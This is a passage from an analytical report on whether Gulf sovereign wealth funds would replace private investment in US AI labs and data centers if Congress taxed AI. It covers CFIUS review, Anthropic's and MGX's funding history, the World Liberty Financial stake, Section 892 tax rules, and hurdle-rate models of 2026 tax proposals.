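Passive stakes are attractive because CFIUS, the US committee that reviews foreign investments for national-security risk, can block a deal or attach conditions, according to Sidley's *U.S. Treasury Publishes Its Proposal for a “Fast Track” CFIUS Known Investor* (2026). The formal order to stop a deal comes from the president. Conditions might deny the investor access to certain technology or require American citizens to run part of the business.

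The committee can review any deal that could give a foreign investor control of an American business. Control means the power to decide important matters, which an investor can have with much less than half the shares. A purchase of 10 percent or less of the votes doesn't count as control if the investor intends to be passive.

In 2018 Congress let the committee review some smaller investments in businesses that handle critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. A frontier lab probably qualifies because of its technology, its users' data or both. The committee can review even a small stake if it gives the investor access to important nonpublic technical information, a board seat or observer, or a say in major decisions about the technology or data. Most filings are voluntary, but an investor that is at least 49 percent owned by a foreign government must generally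 file before it acquires a quarter or more of the votes.

A full review can take 45 days, and an investigation can add another 45. Funding rounds often move faster, and a lab with plenty of willing investors has little reason to wait for one of them. An investor that gives up board seats and technical information can usually avoid the delay, along with questions about its owners and its dealings with China. Tax is another reason to stay passive, because a foreign government that takes effective control of a business can lose its tax exemption on income from that business. Gulf funds give up little by accepting these terms, since they could not outvote the people who control the labs anyway.

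Investments in data centers are harder to keep passive than investments in labs. MGX was to become the largest shareholder in Aligned, and an owner that large normally wants a say in budgets, tenants and construction. If a tax drove private owners out of such companies, Gulf funds that replaced them would face CFIUS review more often than funds that bought a few percent of a lab.

The Trump administration wants to speed up reviews for investors it trusts. Its February 2025 investment policy encouraged investors from allied and partner countries that "avoid partnering with United States foreign adversaries", as HSF Kramer's *Observations on the CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026) recounts. In May 2025 the Treasury, which chairs CFIUS, announced a fast track called the Known Investor Program. The Treasury asked for public comments on the design in February 2026, with a deadline of March 18,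 according to Cleary Trade Watch's *Treasury Seeks Public Input on CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026).

Under the proposal, investors would submit information about themselves before they had a deal to report, so the committee could start checking early. They would need a history of dealing with CFIUS, a clean compliance record and limited ties to adversary countries through their owners, staff and suppliers, according to Hughes Hubbard's *CFIUS Seeks Public Input on Proposed Known Investor Program* (2026). These requirements might favor funds with long investment records in the United States over MGX, which is only a few years old. MGX also has close ties to G42, and the committee could still ask about G42's past dealings with Huawei. A fund that has avoided CFIUS by buying passive stakes may have too little filing history to qualify.

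Swift and Soh (2026), in *Strengthening Transparency, Eligibility, and Jurisdictional Scope in Investment Reviews*, support the program if the Treasury designs it well. They argue that CFIUS would spend less time on low-risk investors and more on dangerous deals. CSIS's *Foreign Investment Attraction and CFIUS* discusses the risk that an adversary might gain access through an investor from a friendly country. It gives the example of a German drug company that wanted to buy another German company with American operations. CFIUS flagged the deal because a Chinese investment firm owned the buyer. CFIUS would need to make similar checks on Gulf funds that invest alongside Chinese partners elsewhere.

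### Anthropic's changing position on Gulf money

Anthropic was choosing among Gulf states before it took new money from any of them. FTX bought about 8 percent of Anthropic for $500 million in 2021, and its bankruptcy estate put the shares up for sale in 2024 to repay customers. Sovereign funds were among those interested, according to PYMNTS's *FTX’s Stake in Anthropic Draws Sovereign Wealth Fund Investors*.

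Anthropic ruled out Saudi buyers for FTX's stake in the company. One person familiar with the talks told CNBC that Anthropic's executives had cited national security, according to The Block's *OpenAI rival Anthropic selling FTX stake but Saudi buyers left out*. The sale would not have raised money for Anthropic, which was trying to keep the Saudi government off its list of shareholders.

Anthropic did not object to Abu Dhabi as it had to Saudi Arabia. ATIC, a company associated with Mubadala, was the largest buyer of FTX's stake in Anthropic, ahead of the trading firm Jane Street, funds managed by Fidelity and the venture firm HOF Capital, according to BTW Media's *FTX to sell majority of stake in Anthropic for US$884 million*. Both Saudi Arabia and the UAE are authoritarian monarchies, so Anthropic's objection can't have been simply to money from undemocratic states. It is unclear why it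 treated them differently.

By July 2025, Anthropic planned to seek new investment from the UAE and Qatar. Chief executive Dario Amodei told staff about the plan in a message that WIRED obtained, and said it would "enrich dictators", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*. Amodei had previously argued that democracies should set the terms on which powerful AI enters the world.

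Amodei's reasoning was mainly competitive. He told staff in a message that the Middle East had "easily $100B or more" to invest, and that without access to that money Anthropic would find it "substantially harder to stay on the frontier". He also said it was hard to run a business on the rule that no bad person should ever benefit from its success. "I really wish we weren't in this position, but we are," he wrote, as The American Bazaar reported.

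According to WIRED, Amodei also saw that the prospect of investing in later rounds could give Gulf governments some soft power over Anthropic. The plan was to accept financial investment but refuse further requests, such as for large data centers in the region. *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment* (Kurko, 2025) called the decision an "ethical reversal". It was a reversal on taking the money, but Amodei still distinguished between letting an authoritarian government profit from AI and letting it control the computing power.

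Anthropic named QIA as an investor less than two months after the leak, and MGX joined the next round, in February 2026. Zawya's *Qatar's QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round* reported that QIA also took part in the May round, although GIC (2026) does not list QIA among the significant investors. Anthropic has not named a Saudi fund as an investor in any of these rounds.

Amodei's forecast that it would be much harder to compete without Gulf money looks too pessimistic in hindsight, because Anthropic's later funding rounds would probably have succeeded without Gulf investors. He could not have been sure of that in July 2025, when the company was worth far less and had not yet completed its largest rounds. A tax on AI profits might make his argument persuasive again by reducing what other investors would pay for shares.

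The listing has also weakened Anthropic's ability to choose its owners. PIF can now buy shares on the Nasdaq through a broker, and a small passive purchase would not normally need CFIUS approval. Anthropic can still choose whom to invite into a private placement, but it can't stop a government from buying shares on the stock market, so its voting structure now protects it better than its choice of investors does.

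### World Liberty Financial

The most disputed Emirati investment linked to AI policy is in World Liberty Financial, which President Trump's family and business partners founded in 2024 to offer lending and other financial services using cryptocurrency. The company is also close to Steve Witkoff, one of Trump's main advisers, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

In January 2025, four days before Trump took office, two aides to Sheikh Tahnoon signed an agreement to buy 49 percent of World Liberty for $500 million. Eric Trump, the president's son, signed for the company. The Wall Street Journal revealed the deal a year later, and World Liberty confirmed it to Weiss (2026, *How a ‘spy sheikh’ bought 49% of the Trump family’s flagship crypto*). The Journal reported that the buyers paid half the money upfront and that $187 million of that went to entities the Trump family controls,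 according to The Block's *President Trump says he was unaware of $500 million UAE investment*.

The two aides also held senior positions at G42, which was trying to get American chips. G42 executives received seats on World Liberty's board, according to Crypto News Australia's *UAE-Backed Fund Bought 49% of Trump-Linked Crypto Firm*. If so, people from Tahnoon's AI company had a formal role in a Trump family business. No Gulf fund is known to have such a role at an American lab. Another G42 executive, Fiacc Larkin, was an adviser to World Liberty, Weiss reports.

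World Liberty benefited again when MGX used World Liberty's stablecoin, USD1, to invest $2 billion in Binance. Each coin is supposed to be worth one dollar. The issuer holds assets to back the coins and can usually keep the interest on those assets. At 4 percent interest, $2 billion would earn $80 million a year for as long as the coins remained in circulation.

Critics accuse Tahnoon of paying the president's family while seeking a decision from the president. In May 2025 the administration announced its AI partnership with the UAE, and that November it approved chips for G42. The Pulse of NH's *White House faces questions over UAE royal’s investment* reports that disclosure of the investment raised concern about a conflict of interest. Senator Elizabeth Warren made a similar objection when the administration eased controls on exports to the UAE in July 2026.

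The White House denied any conflict. Its spokesperson Anna Kelly told Weiss that Trump's assets were in a trust his children manage. Asked about the investment in February 2026, Trump said "I don't know about it" and added that his family was handling the business, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Denies Knowledge of $500 Million Abu Dhabi Crypto Stake* (2026). World Liberty called any connection with the chip decisions "100% false" and said it was wrong to hold a private American company to a unique standard when it raised money. G42 did not immediately respond to Weiss's request for comment.

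The trust may keep Trump from managing the assets, but a payment to his family can still create a conflict of interest if he knows about it or benefits from it. No public evidence shows that anyone promised chips in return for the investment. The administration had other reasons to approve the chips, including Emirati investment in American data centers and competition with China. It also approved the same number for Humain, a Saudi company with no known stake in World Liberty. The timing and the people involved justify an investigation, but they don't prove that the chips were approved in exchange for the investment.

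If Abu Dhabi was seeking goodwill, the $500 million investment would have been a far cheaper way to get it than replacing private money in AI. Filling a $10 billion funding gap would cost 20 times as much. The goodwill also might not outlast the administration, whereas a tax would affect data center investors for as long as Congress kept it.

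## How US tax law treats a foreign state's investments

Unlike most private investors, a Gulf sovereign fund can claim Section 892, the US tax exemption for foreign governments. The exemption covers only the fund's own tax, so a lab with a sovereign shareholder still owes the ordinary 21 percent federal tax on its profits.

### Who counts as a foreign government

The exemption covers governing bodies, such as ministries, and separate legal entities that a state controls. *IRS Issues Final and Proposed Section 892 Regulations* (Wise, Cohen and Ziny, 2026) lists four conditions for a separate entity. A single state must own and control all of it, it must be organized under that state's law, its earnings must not benefit any private person, and its assets must go to the state if it closes. Sovereign wealth funds typically meet these conditions. Political subdivisions also qualify, so Abu Dhabi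 can use the exemption even though it is an emirate, not a country.

State-linked companies often don't qualify for the tax exemption for foreign governments. G42 doesn't because Microsoft and Silver Lake own part of it. Humain would have trouble qualifying even if the Saudi state owned every share, because it runs an AI business, and state-owned businesses can't use the exemption. The SpaceX shares Humain received for its $3 billion investment in xAI therefore probably don't qualify.

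### How a fund loses the exemption

Section 892 exempts a foreign state from US tax on dividends, interest and gains from American stocks, bonds and other securities, and on interest from bank deposits. It also removes withholding tax, which the payer deducts before the money leaves the country (HSF Kramer, 2026). The exemption does not cover income from commercial activity.

The Internal Revenue Service published its final rules, *Income of Foreign Governments and of International Organizations*, in December 2025. Under these rules, commercial activity includes almost anything people ordinarily do to earn income, anywhere in the world, regardless of motive. A state that rented out a data center to companies to gain political influence rather than money would still be engaged in commercial activity. The exceptions include governmental functions and buying, holding and trading securities for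 the state's own account, however large the volume.

The exemption also excludes income from a controlled commercial entity, which is a business that a foreign government effectively controls or owns at least half of. If an American data-center company pays $100 million a year in dividends, a fund with 49 percent of the shares and no other influence over the company receives $49 million and owes no US tax. With 50 percent, the fund would receive $50 million, but the company would be a controlled commercial entity. The usual 30 percent tax on dividends to foreigners would take $15 million and leave the fund $35 million, which is $14 million less than it would keep with 49 percent.

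A state can't avoid the threshold by dividing its shares among several funds. If Mubadala owned 30 percent of the company and ADIA 25 percent, Abu Dhabi would own 55 percent.

A fund that engages in commercial activity itself risks much more, because it can become a controlled commercial entity and lose the exemption on all its income. Wise and colleagues call this an "all-or-nothing" risk. A fund with $1 billion of American dividends could owe $300 million because of a side business that earned $1 million.

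Under the December 2025 rules, a fund that engages in commercial activity by mistake keeps its exemption on other income if it took reasonable care to avoid the activity, kept proper records, and ended the activity within 180 days of discovering it. The IRS treats the mistake as reasonable if the fund had adequate written policies and the activity made up no more than 5 percent of its assets and no more than 5 percent of its income. Funds can also put riskier investments in separate companies, so that a problem with one doesn't affect the rest.

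These rules favor small, passive stakes, which CFIUS also scrutinizes least. A fund that wants to buy more of the industry gets better tax treatment by taking 5 percent of ten companies than by taking 50 percent of one.

### Four investors compared

The table shows federal tax on $100 of income from an American corporation. The figures are for an individual in the top tax bracket who has held the shares for more than a year, a pension fund that has not borrowed to buy its shares, and a sovereign fund that qualifies for Section 892 and does not control the company. A company is property-heavy if American real estate makes up at least half the value of its real estate and business assets.

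| Investor | Tax on a $100 dividend | Tax on a $100 share gain | Tax on a $100 gain from a property-heavy company |
|---|---|---|---|
| US individual | $23.80 | $23.80 | $23.80 |
| US pension fund | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Private Gulf investor | $30 | $0 | About $20 |
| Sovereign fund | $0 | $0 | $0 |

A private Gulf investor pays the full 30 percent US tax on dividends because none of the four Gulf states has a general income-tax treaty with the United States that would lower it. But the United States does not normally tax foreigners' gains from selling American shares. The main exception is for shares in companies that hold mostly real estate, where an individual pays up to 20 percent of the gain and a corporation pays 21 percent.

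Section 892 therefore does little for an investor in a lab that pays no dividends. If MGX sold its Anthropic shares, it would normally owe no US tax on its $20 billion gain, even without the exemption. Hussain Sajwani, the private Emirati developer who bought some of FTX's Anthropic shares, would normally owe no US tax on his gain either. Amazon and Google, by contrast, would owe the 21 percent corporate tax on theirs.

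The exemption would matter more if a lab began to pay dividends, but even then the benefit might be small. If Anthropic paid out $10 billion a year and a Gulf fund owned 2 percent, the fund would receive $200 million and save $60 million in tax. That saving would add about 0.2 percentage points to the yearly return on a stake worth $26 billion.

The benefit can be far larger in data centers, which pay out more of their income. In the earlier example, a fund that invested $1 billion in a data center received $160 million a year. If all of it were dividends, the exemption would save $48 million, or 4.8 percentage points of return a year. That is more than twice Abu Dhabi's hypothetical strategic premium of two points.

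Data-center owners can preserve this benefit by organizing the company as a real estate investment trust, which pays little or no corporate tax if it distributes its income to shareholders. A sovereign fund with a minority stake can then receive rental income with almost no US tax on either the trust or the fund. A private Gulf investor in the same trust would still pay tax on the dividends.

### Shares in a data center

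A data-center corporation that owns the land and buildings but not the chips will probably be property-heavy, though it may not be if it also owns the chips. In the earlier $10 billion project, which includes $6 billion of chips, real estate would be at most 40 percent if the chips count as ordinary equipment.

The IRS automatically treats a property-heavy American corporation as engaged in commercial activity, so a fund that owns half of one, or effectively controls it, loses the tax exemption on dividends from the corporation and on any gain from selling its stake. A fund with a smaller, passive stake can keep both free of tax. The exemption does not cover profit from selling land and buildings the fund owns directly.

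Until December 2025, a sovereign fund's own foreign holding company could fall under the automatic rule if it held too much American property. The final rules limit the automatic rule to American corporations. They also protect certain American holding companies that own only minority stakes in property-heavy corporations, because investors had relied on an earlier proposal and would have had to restructure at considerable cost.

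Partnerships are riskier for a sovereign fund. A partnership normally pays no income tax itself, but its partners pay tax on their shares of the profit, and the IRS generally treats the partnership's business as the partners' own. If a fund's share of an operating data center's profit is $20 million, the fund owes at least $4.2 million in tax at the corporate rate. The bigger risk is that the fund could lose its exemption on its other income because of the partnership's business.

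The December 2025 rules let a passive partner avoid this. The fund must have limited liability, no authority to act for the partnership, no control over it and no part in its daily management. A fund that holds 5 percent or less of the partnership can meet a simpler test, which mainly requires limited liability, no authority to act for the partnership and no managing role. Either way, the fund still pays tax on its share of the business profit.

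A state-owned investor can lose its tax exemption by holding a fairly modest right in a partnership. In one IRS example, the investor owns 20 percent of a partnership that runs an office building. It has no control, but a side agreement lets it review and advise on important contracts and expenses. The IRS concludes that this is participation in daily management, which makes the investor a controlled commercial entity. The rules are less strict for oversight of rare, major decisions, such as whether to dissolve the partnership. A Gulf fund with the right to advise on a data center's power contracts could therefore put its whole exemption at risk, while one that could only object to a merger probably would not.

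The fund could instead hold its partnership share through a separate corporation. The corporation would pay tax on the data center's profit, and if the fund controlled it, its dividends to the fund would be taxable too. But the fund would keep its tax exemption on its other investments.

### A loan that the fund negotiates itself

Gulf funds could also replace lost private money by lending to data centers. Under the existing rules, loans generally count as investments, but a lender in a banking or similar business is engaged in commercial activity. It is unclear how much lending would put a fund in such a business.

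In December 2025, the IRS (2025) proposed to treat every purchase of debt, including making a new loan, as commercial activity unless the buyer or lender could show that it was an investment. Two kinds of purchase would automatically count as investments. One is buying bonds in a public offering registered with US regulators, as long as the underwriters are unrelated to the buyer. The other is buying debt on an established market from someone other than the borrower, without having helped negotiate its terms.

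Data-center loans are often private, so many would need a case-by-case review. The IRS would look at who approached whom, who set the terms, whether the lender earned fees, how much of the debt it bought and how much of the borrower it owned. The review is meant to distinguish a return on capital from payment for arranging a loan.

In the IRS's first example, a state-owned investor with no shares in a company offers it a loan, negotiates the terms and provides the money. That counts as commercial activity, even though it is a single loan. In another example, the investor owns 80 percent of a company whose shares are worth $100 million and lends it $50 million. This loan counts as an investment because it is modest compared with the value of the investor's shares. Buying privately placed bonds arranged by independent banks also counts as an investment, if the investor takes less than a third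 of each issue and another buyer takes more.

Suppose a Gulf fund negotiated a $1 billion loan to a data center at 7 percent interest and also received $500 million a year in American dividends. The loan would earn $70 million a year. If the loan ended the fund's tax exemption, the fund would owe $150 million a year on the dividends alone. It would do better to refuse the loan or to lend through a separate company. Wise and colleagues point out that the loan could end the exemption even if an ordinary foreign lender would owe no tax on the interest.

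### What would count as effective control

The IRS also proposed a broad definition of effective control. A state would have it if its shares, contracts, loans or business relationships, alone or together, let it control a company's operations, management, board decisions or major investor decisions. A 40 percent stake would not give a state effective control if it came with no vetoes, no power to choose most of the directors and no other influence. A fund with a much smaller stake would have effective control if it could appoint a director with the power to veto the budget or dismiss the manager. Even a lender with no shares could have it if it could veto the budget, new borrowing and large purchases.

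No Gulf fund is known to have such powers at a frontier lab. The IRS would consider business relationships, including Abu Dhabi's hosting of an OpenAI data center, but hosting about a tenth of the planned Stargate capacity is far from controlling OpenAI. The proposal is a bigger problem for data-center investors, because a fund that puts $1 billion into a project usually wants some say over its budget and borrowing.

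### Objections and the relief of June 2026

Investors and their advisers objected strongly in 18 comment letters, according to EY's summary in Bramwell's *Treasury, IRS Provide Section 892 Tax Relief for Sovereign Investors* (2026). They argued that the lending test listed factors without explaining how to weigh them, and that the definition of control could include ordinary protections for minority investors. They have a good case on vetoes, because being able to stop a company from taking on ruinous debt is not the same as running it. The IRS had asked for comments on when a veto should count as control. Wise and colleagues give the agency some credit for addressing loans at all, but say it avoided the harder and more common cases.

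The Treasury Department (2026) responded with transitional relief, published in the Federal Register on June 1. The new tests would not apply until at least 90 days after the final rules appeared, or until the start of the investor's next tax year if that was later. Loans and stakes acquired before then would stay under the old rules, as would later purchases the investor had already made a binding commitment to complete.

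A fund's existing stakes would stay protected until it bought new interests that were enough by themselves to give it effective control. Suppose a fund owned 20 percent of a data-center company under the old rules. It could buy another 5 percent with no special rights and keep its protection. But if a tax drove out a private co-owner and the fund bought that owner's 25 percent stake, with a veto over the budget, the new test would apply. The relief therefore protects money already invested better than money that would replace departing investors. KPMG (2026) notes that it is unclear what happens if a fund changes the terms of an old stake without buying a new one.

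The June proposal changed only the dates. The Treasury said it was still considering the rules themselves and wanted to support "current and future sovereign wealth fund investment in the United States". The law firm Dechert says a broader overhaul is underway. The comment period closed on July 31, 2026, and the Treasury does not appear to have issued final lending and control rules since. The December 2025 final rules on partnerships and property-heavy companies are already in force.

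### When MGX manages outsiders' money

To qualify as a foreign government, an entity must belong entirely to one state. MGX's $49 billion fund includes outside investors, so the fund itself can't qualify. MGX, which manages the fund, may also fail this test if G42, one of its founding partners, owns shares in it.

Abu Dhabi could still keep its exemption if the fund is a partnership, because each partner is then taxed separately. Suppose the fund receives a $100 dividend, of which $60 belongs to a qualifying Abu Dhabi entity, $20 to an American pension fund and $20 to a private Gulf investor. Only the private investor owes tax, which comes to $6. If the fund were a foreign corporation, it would owe $30 on the same dividend, and the exempt investors would bear part of that tax. The fund's legal form does not appear to be public, but a partnership would suit these investors much better.

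A state-owned manager that earns fees from outside investors could also lose the exemption on shares it holds in its own name, because providing a service for fees is commercial activity. Abu Dhabi can avoid this by having Mubadala or another entity hold the state's share of the fund while MGX manages it.

That arrangement works best if the fund holds only securities. Under the proposed rules, a state automatically controls any partnership that its own company manages. If a partnership run by a state-controlled MGX operated a data center directly, Abu Dhabi could not call its share passive, and the entity that held the share could lose its exemption on other income. The fund could reduce this risk by owning the data center through a corporation. Outside money makes little difference to the tax on lab shares, since most foreigners and pension funds already owe no US tax when they sell them.

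### Section 899

In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a tax bill that would have taken the exemption away from some governments. Its proposed Section 899 targeted countries whose taxes Republican lawmakers considered unfair to American companies. Those taxes included digital services taxes, which mainly affect large technology companies, and taxes under the part of the international minimum-tax agreement that lets one country tax a company because another taxed it too little.

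The US tax rate on investors from those countries would have risen by five percentage points a year, to as much as 20 points above the normal rate. Their governments would also have lost the Section 892 exemption, so a sovereign fund that had paid nothing on American dividends could eventually have paid 50 percent.

Congress dropped the proposed Section 899 before the bill became law in July 2025. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had asked Congress to remove it after the G7 countries agreed to exempt American companies from parts of the minimum tax. Investors had also warned that it would drive foreign money out of American markets. Republican leaders of the tax committees said they could bring it back if other countries broke the agreement.

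Section 899 would probably not have applied to the four Gulf states at first, because none had a digital services tax or the disputed part of the minimum tax. The UAE, Qatar and Kuwait had introduced 15 percent minimum taxes on large multinational companies, but the bill did not automatically treat a minimum tax on profits earned at home as unfair. The Treasury could have added other taxes it considered discriminatory, so whether the Gulf states stayed unaffected would have depended partly on their relations with the administration. If passed as written, Section 899 would have given Gulf funds an advantage over investors from countries such as France and the United Kingdom, which had taxes the bill treated as unfair.

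## Which taxes would open a gap that sovereign funds could fill

Section 892 helps a Gulf fund most when other investors pay a tax that the fund doesn't. Whether the fund would replace private money lost to a tax on AI profits therefore depends partly on whether the company or its owners pay it. A simple model of hurdle rates shows how much difference this makes.

### Two investors and two hurdle rates

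Suppose an AI project earns a yearly return R on its owners' money before tax. The company pays tax at rate c, which leaves (1 − c)R. A taxable investor then pays tax at rate p and keeps (1 − c)(1 − p)R. If the investor could earn k after tax elsewhere, at similar risk, the project is worthwhile only if R is at least

k / [(1 − c)(1 − p)]

A sovereign fund bears its part of the company's tax but doesn't pay p. It will also give up s, its strategic premium, in exchange for chips or influence. The fund therefore needs R to be at least

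(k − s) / (1 − c)

The table uses a k of 10 percent. The first row has the current federal corporate rate of 21 percent and an investor-level rate of 20 percent.

| Tax rates | Taxable investor | Fund with s = 1% | Fund with s = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 21%, p = 20% | 15.8% | 11.4% | 12.7% |
| c = 35%, p = 20% | 19.2% | 13.8% | 15.4% |
| c = 21%, p = 40% | 21.1% | 11.4% | 12.7% |

At today's rates, the fund will accept a project that earns 4.4 percentage points less than a taxable investor needs. The tax exemption accounts for about 3 of those points and the strategic premium for the rest, so even a fund that cared only about profit would accept a lower return than a taxable investor.

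Raising the company-level rate to 35 percent raises both investors' hurdles by a little over a fifth, because both own companies that pay the tax. Raising the investor-level rate from 20 to 40 percent raises the taxable investor's hurdle by a third but doesn't change the sovereign fund's, with or without a strategic premium.

### What the fund would earn after each tax

A low hurdle rate lets a fund accept projects with lower returns, but a tax may not give the fund any more reason to invest than it had before. Whether it does depends on what the fund can earn from a project that taxable investors find barely worthwhile.

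Today such a project earns 15.8 percent before tax and 12.5 percent after the company pays its tax. If the company-level rate rises to 35 percent, taxable investors will require 19.2 percent before tax, which again leaves 12.5 percent after the company's tax. The fund earns 12.5 percent in both cases, so the higher rate does not make AI more attractive to it.

If the investor-level rate is 40 percent instead, the project has to earn 21.1 percent before tax, or 16.7 percent after corporate tax. The fund keeps the full 16.7 percent. Its return rises by about 4 points because taxable investors will pay less for the same shares, which gives the fund a strong reason to buy more.

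A fund could still take over projects that private investors abandoned because of the increase in the company-level tax. Those projects earn between 15.8 and 19.2 percent before tax, so at a 35 percent rate they would pay the fund between 10.3 and 12.5 percent, and it needs only 9. But the fund could already have financed projects that paid 10.3 percent before the increase, because taxable investors refused anything below 12.5. If it lacked the money or staff to do so then, a higher corporate rate would not supply them. The increase would also make the fund drop its own projects that earn between 11.4 and 13.8 percent before tax.

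### Other investors who escape the tax

American pension funds pay no investor-level tax on these shares, and most foreigners pay none on their gains, so they have the same hurdle as a sovereign fund with no strategic premium. If the investor-level tax rose, they could earn the same 16.7 percent as a Gulf fund and would compete with it for the cheaper shares. Gulf money would matter only once these other investors had bought as much as they wanted.

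Pension funds and foreigners may already own enough AI shares to set the price. If so, a higher investor-level tax would mostly move shares from taxable owners to exempt ones, with little effect on the labs. A company-level tax would still reduce investment, because it lowers returns for exempt owners too. At a 35 percent rate, the pre-tax return that pension funds require would rise from 12.7 percent to 15.4 percent, and they would abandon projects earning between those two figures. A Gulf fund willing to accept an after-tax return one point lower would fund any of the abandoned projects that earned more than 13.8 percent. If the projects were spread evenly over that range, it would fund about 56 percent of them. A Gulf fund that required the same return as the pension funds would fund none.

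Even taxable investors often pay less than the official rate. Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel (2026) explain in *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI* that investors owe nothing on a gain until they sell, and that the gain escapes income tax if they die holding the shares. An investor who needs 10 percent a year after a 20 percent tax must earn 12.5 percent if the tax is due every year, but only 11.6 percent if it is due once, after ten years. The deferred tax is equivalent to an annual tax of about 14 percent, so the model's 20 percent rate overstates the fund's advantage over a patient founder or venture investor.

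### Taxes that leave the hurdle unchanged

Full expensing can cancel the company-level tax on a new investment. If a profitable company spends $100 on equipment and deducts it all at once, its tax bill falls by $21, so the equipment costs it $79. The company later keeps 79 percent of the income after tax, having paid 79 percent of the cost, so its percentage return is the same as with no tax. At a 35 percent rate, both shares would be 65 percent. With full expensing, the hurdles are therefore 12.5 percent for the taxable investor and 9 percent for the fund, whatever the corporate rate.

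Current law comes close to this for large cloud companies that buy chips. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali 2026) cites effective federal tax rates of 1.4 percent for Amazon and 2.4 percent for Microsoft, although expensing is only one of the reasons. Borrowing can push the tax on a new investment below zero, because the company deducts the interest as well as the cost of the equipment. Expensing does less for the labs. Ramzanali notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI make no profit and so pay no federal corporate income tax. They can only save the deductions for later years, when the deductions will be worth less. The corporate rate matters to the labs' investors because they expect the labs to earn profits later.

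A tax on pure economic rent leaves both hurdles alone too, since an investment that earns only the minimum acceptable return owes nothing.

Finally, k falls when Congress taxes every asset. Suppose an investor's best alternative returns 12.5 percent before investor-level tax. The investor keeps 10 percent at a 20 percent tax rate, but only 7.5 percent at a 40 percent rate. If the 40 percent rate also applies to AI, the hurdle is 7.5 percent divided by 0.79 × 0.6, or 15.8 percent, the same as at the 20 percent rate. The 21.1 percent in the table therefore applies only to a tax that raises the rate on investors in AI and no one else. That tax would help Gulf funds most, but none of the main 2026 proposals takes this form, and most would tax companies instead.

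### Measuring the offset

As a formula, the fraction of lost private investment that sovereign money replaces is:

offset share = (sovereign investment with the tax − sovereign investment without it) / (private investment without the tax − private investment with it)

Suppose a tax cuts yearly private investment in AI from $100 billion to $80 billion, and sovereign funds raise theirs from $10 billion to $13 billion. The funds replace $3 billion of the $20 billion lost, so the offset share is 15 percent. If the tax also deterred the sovereign funds and they cut their investment to $9 billion, the offset share would be minus 5 percent.

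The private loss must be net of what other private investors add. If taxable investors withdraw $20 billion and pension funds put in $12 billion, the loss is $8 billion. An extra $2 billion from the Gulf then offsets 25 percent of the loss, although it equals only 10 percent of the amount withdrawn. The offset share can therefore be high even when the Gulf contribution is very small.

### Lost cash and lost returns

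A tax can reduce investment in two ways, and a Gulf fund's willingness to accept a lower return helps with only one of them. Suppose a cloud company plans a $10 billion data center, and Congress charges it a one-time $1 billion tax on past profits. The tax doesn't change what the data center will earn, so private investors have as much reason to fund it as before. The company can borrow the missing $1 billion or sell new shares. A Gulf fund might be one of the investors, but the company doesn't need one that accepts a lower return.

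A permanent tax on the data center's own profits, by contrast, could lead the company not to build even if it has the whole $10 billion in the bank, because its owners could earn more elsewhere. An investor willing to accept a lower return could still fund the project.

That investor would have to own the project or pay extra for the company's shares. Suppose a listed lab could spend $1 billion on a project that returns 10.5 percent a year after company-level tax. The project is worth only $840 million to private owners who need 12.5 percent, but almost $1.2 billion to a Gulf fund that needs 9 percent. If the fund bought new shares at the market price, the lab's other owners would still lose by building. The fund would have to pay about a fifth more than the market price to make the project worthwhile for them. It could buy existing shares on the Nasdaq without paying extra, so it has little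 reason to do this unless it wants the lab to build. The fund can more easily use its lower required return in a data-center project company, where it can own much of the project directly.

### The proposals of 2026

Ramzanali lists 34 possible taxes on AI, from water fees to public ownership. The table shows the model's results for the main federal proposals, assuming a 20 percent investor-level tax and a one-point strategic premium. Several proposals leave out a rate or other details, so some results depend on hypothetical figures, which are explained below. The Wyden row covers only his tax on revenue.

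| Proposal | Main terms | Taxable investor's hurdle | Fund's hurdle |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new tax | 21% on company profit | 15.8% | 11.4% |
| Warner | No immediate deduction for AI data-center equipment | Chips must earn about 5% more | Chips must earn about 4% more |
| Wyden | Low single-digit tax on data-center revenue | 18.5% | 14.0% |
| House token tax | The higher of 2% of token value or 3% of AI revenue, rising with unemployment | 17.3% | 12.9% |
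| Windfall tax with a high threshold | 50% of returns above 16% | 15.8% | 11.4% |
| Windfall tax with a low threshold | 50% of returns above 10% | 21.6% | 12.8% |
| Sanders | Half of all shares, and half of any issued later | 31.6% if new shares pay for the project | 22.8% if new shares pay for the project |

### Warner's limit on deductions

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026* in July. It would end bonus depreciation, the rule that allows full expensing, for AI data centers. Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson write in *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment* that the bill covers data centers that devote at least 20 percent of their use to AI. It exempts those that earn one of the top two ratings under LEED, an environmental standard for buildings.

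Without full expensing, a company would still deduct the full cost of its chips, but over several years. If it buys $6 billion of chips, full expensing saves it $1.26 billion in tax at once. Spreading the deduction evenly over five years would save it $252 million a year, which is worth about $1 billion today to an investor who needs a 12.5 percent annual return. The delay therefore costs roughly $250 million, or 4 percent of the price of the chips. To cover that cost over a five-year life, the chips would have to earn $1.77 billion a year instead of $1.69 billion.

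Delaying the deduction would also hurt a sovereign fund, although a little less because it needs a lower return. The fund would not be exempt, because the company claims the deduction. The labs would lose little for now because they have no taxable profit to deduct from. Profitable companies that own chips, such as Oracle, would lose the most.

Lautz and his co-authors work at the Tax Foundation, a think tank that favors treating all business investment alike. They estimate that Warner's bill would raise $29.9 billion from 2027 to 2036 if the economy stayed the same size, or $18.2 billion after allowing for slower growth. The economy would end up less than 0.05 percent smaller. Most of the revenue would come early, starting with $6.9 billion in 2027. By 2034 the bill would reduce revenue, because companies would have claimed fewer deductions in earlier years and have more left to claim. Lautz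 and his co-authors therefore call the bill mainly a timing shift.

The true effect could be larger than the central estimate, which assumes that the bill would affect $65 billion of investment in 2027. Democratic staff on the Senate Finance Committee put this year's data-center spending by hyperscalers at about $700 billion. Some of that pays for land, buildings or foreign sites, which partly explains the difference. But the estimate also assumes that only half of data centers would reach the 20 percent threshold for AI use, which seems low for those now under construction. The analysis gives a revenue range of $17.5 billion to about $46.5 billion. Even at the high end, the bill would probably drive away too little private money for Gulf funds to make a visible difference.

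### Wyden's tax on data-center revenue

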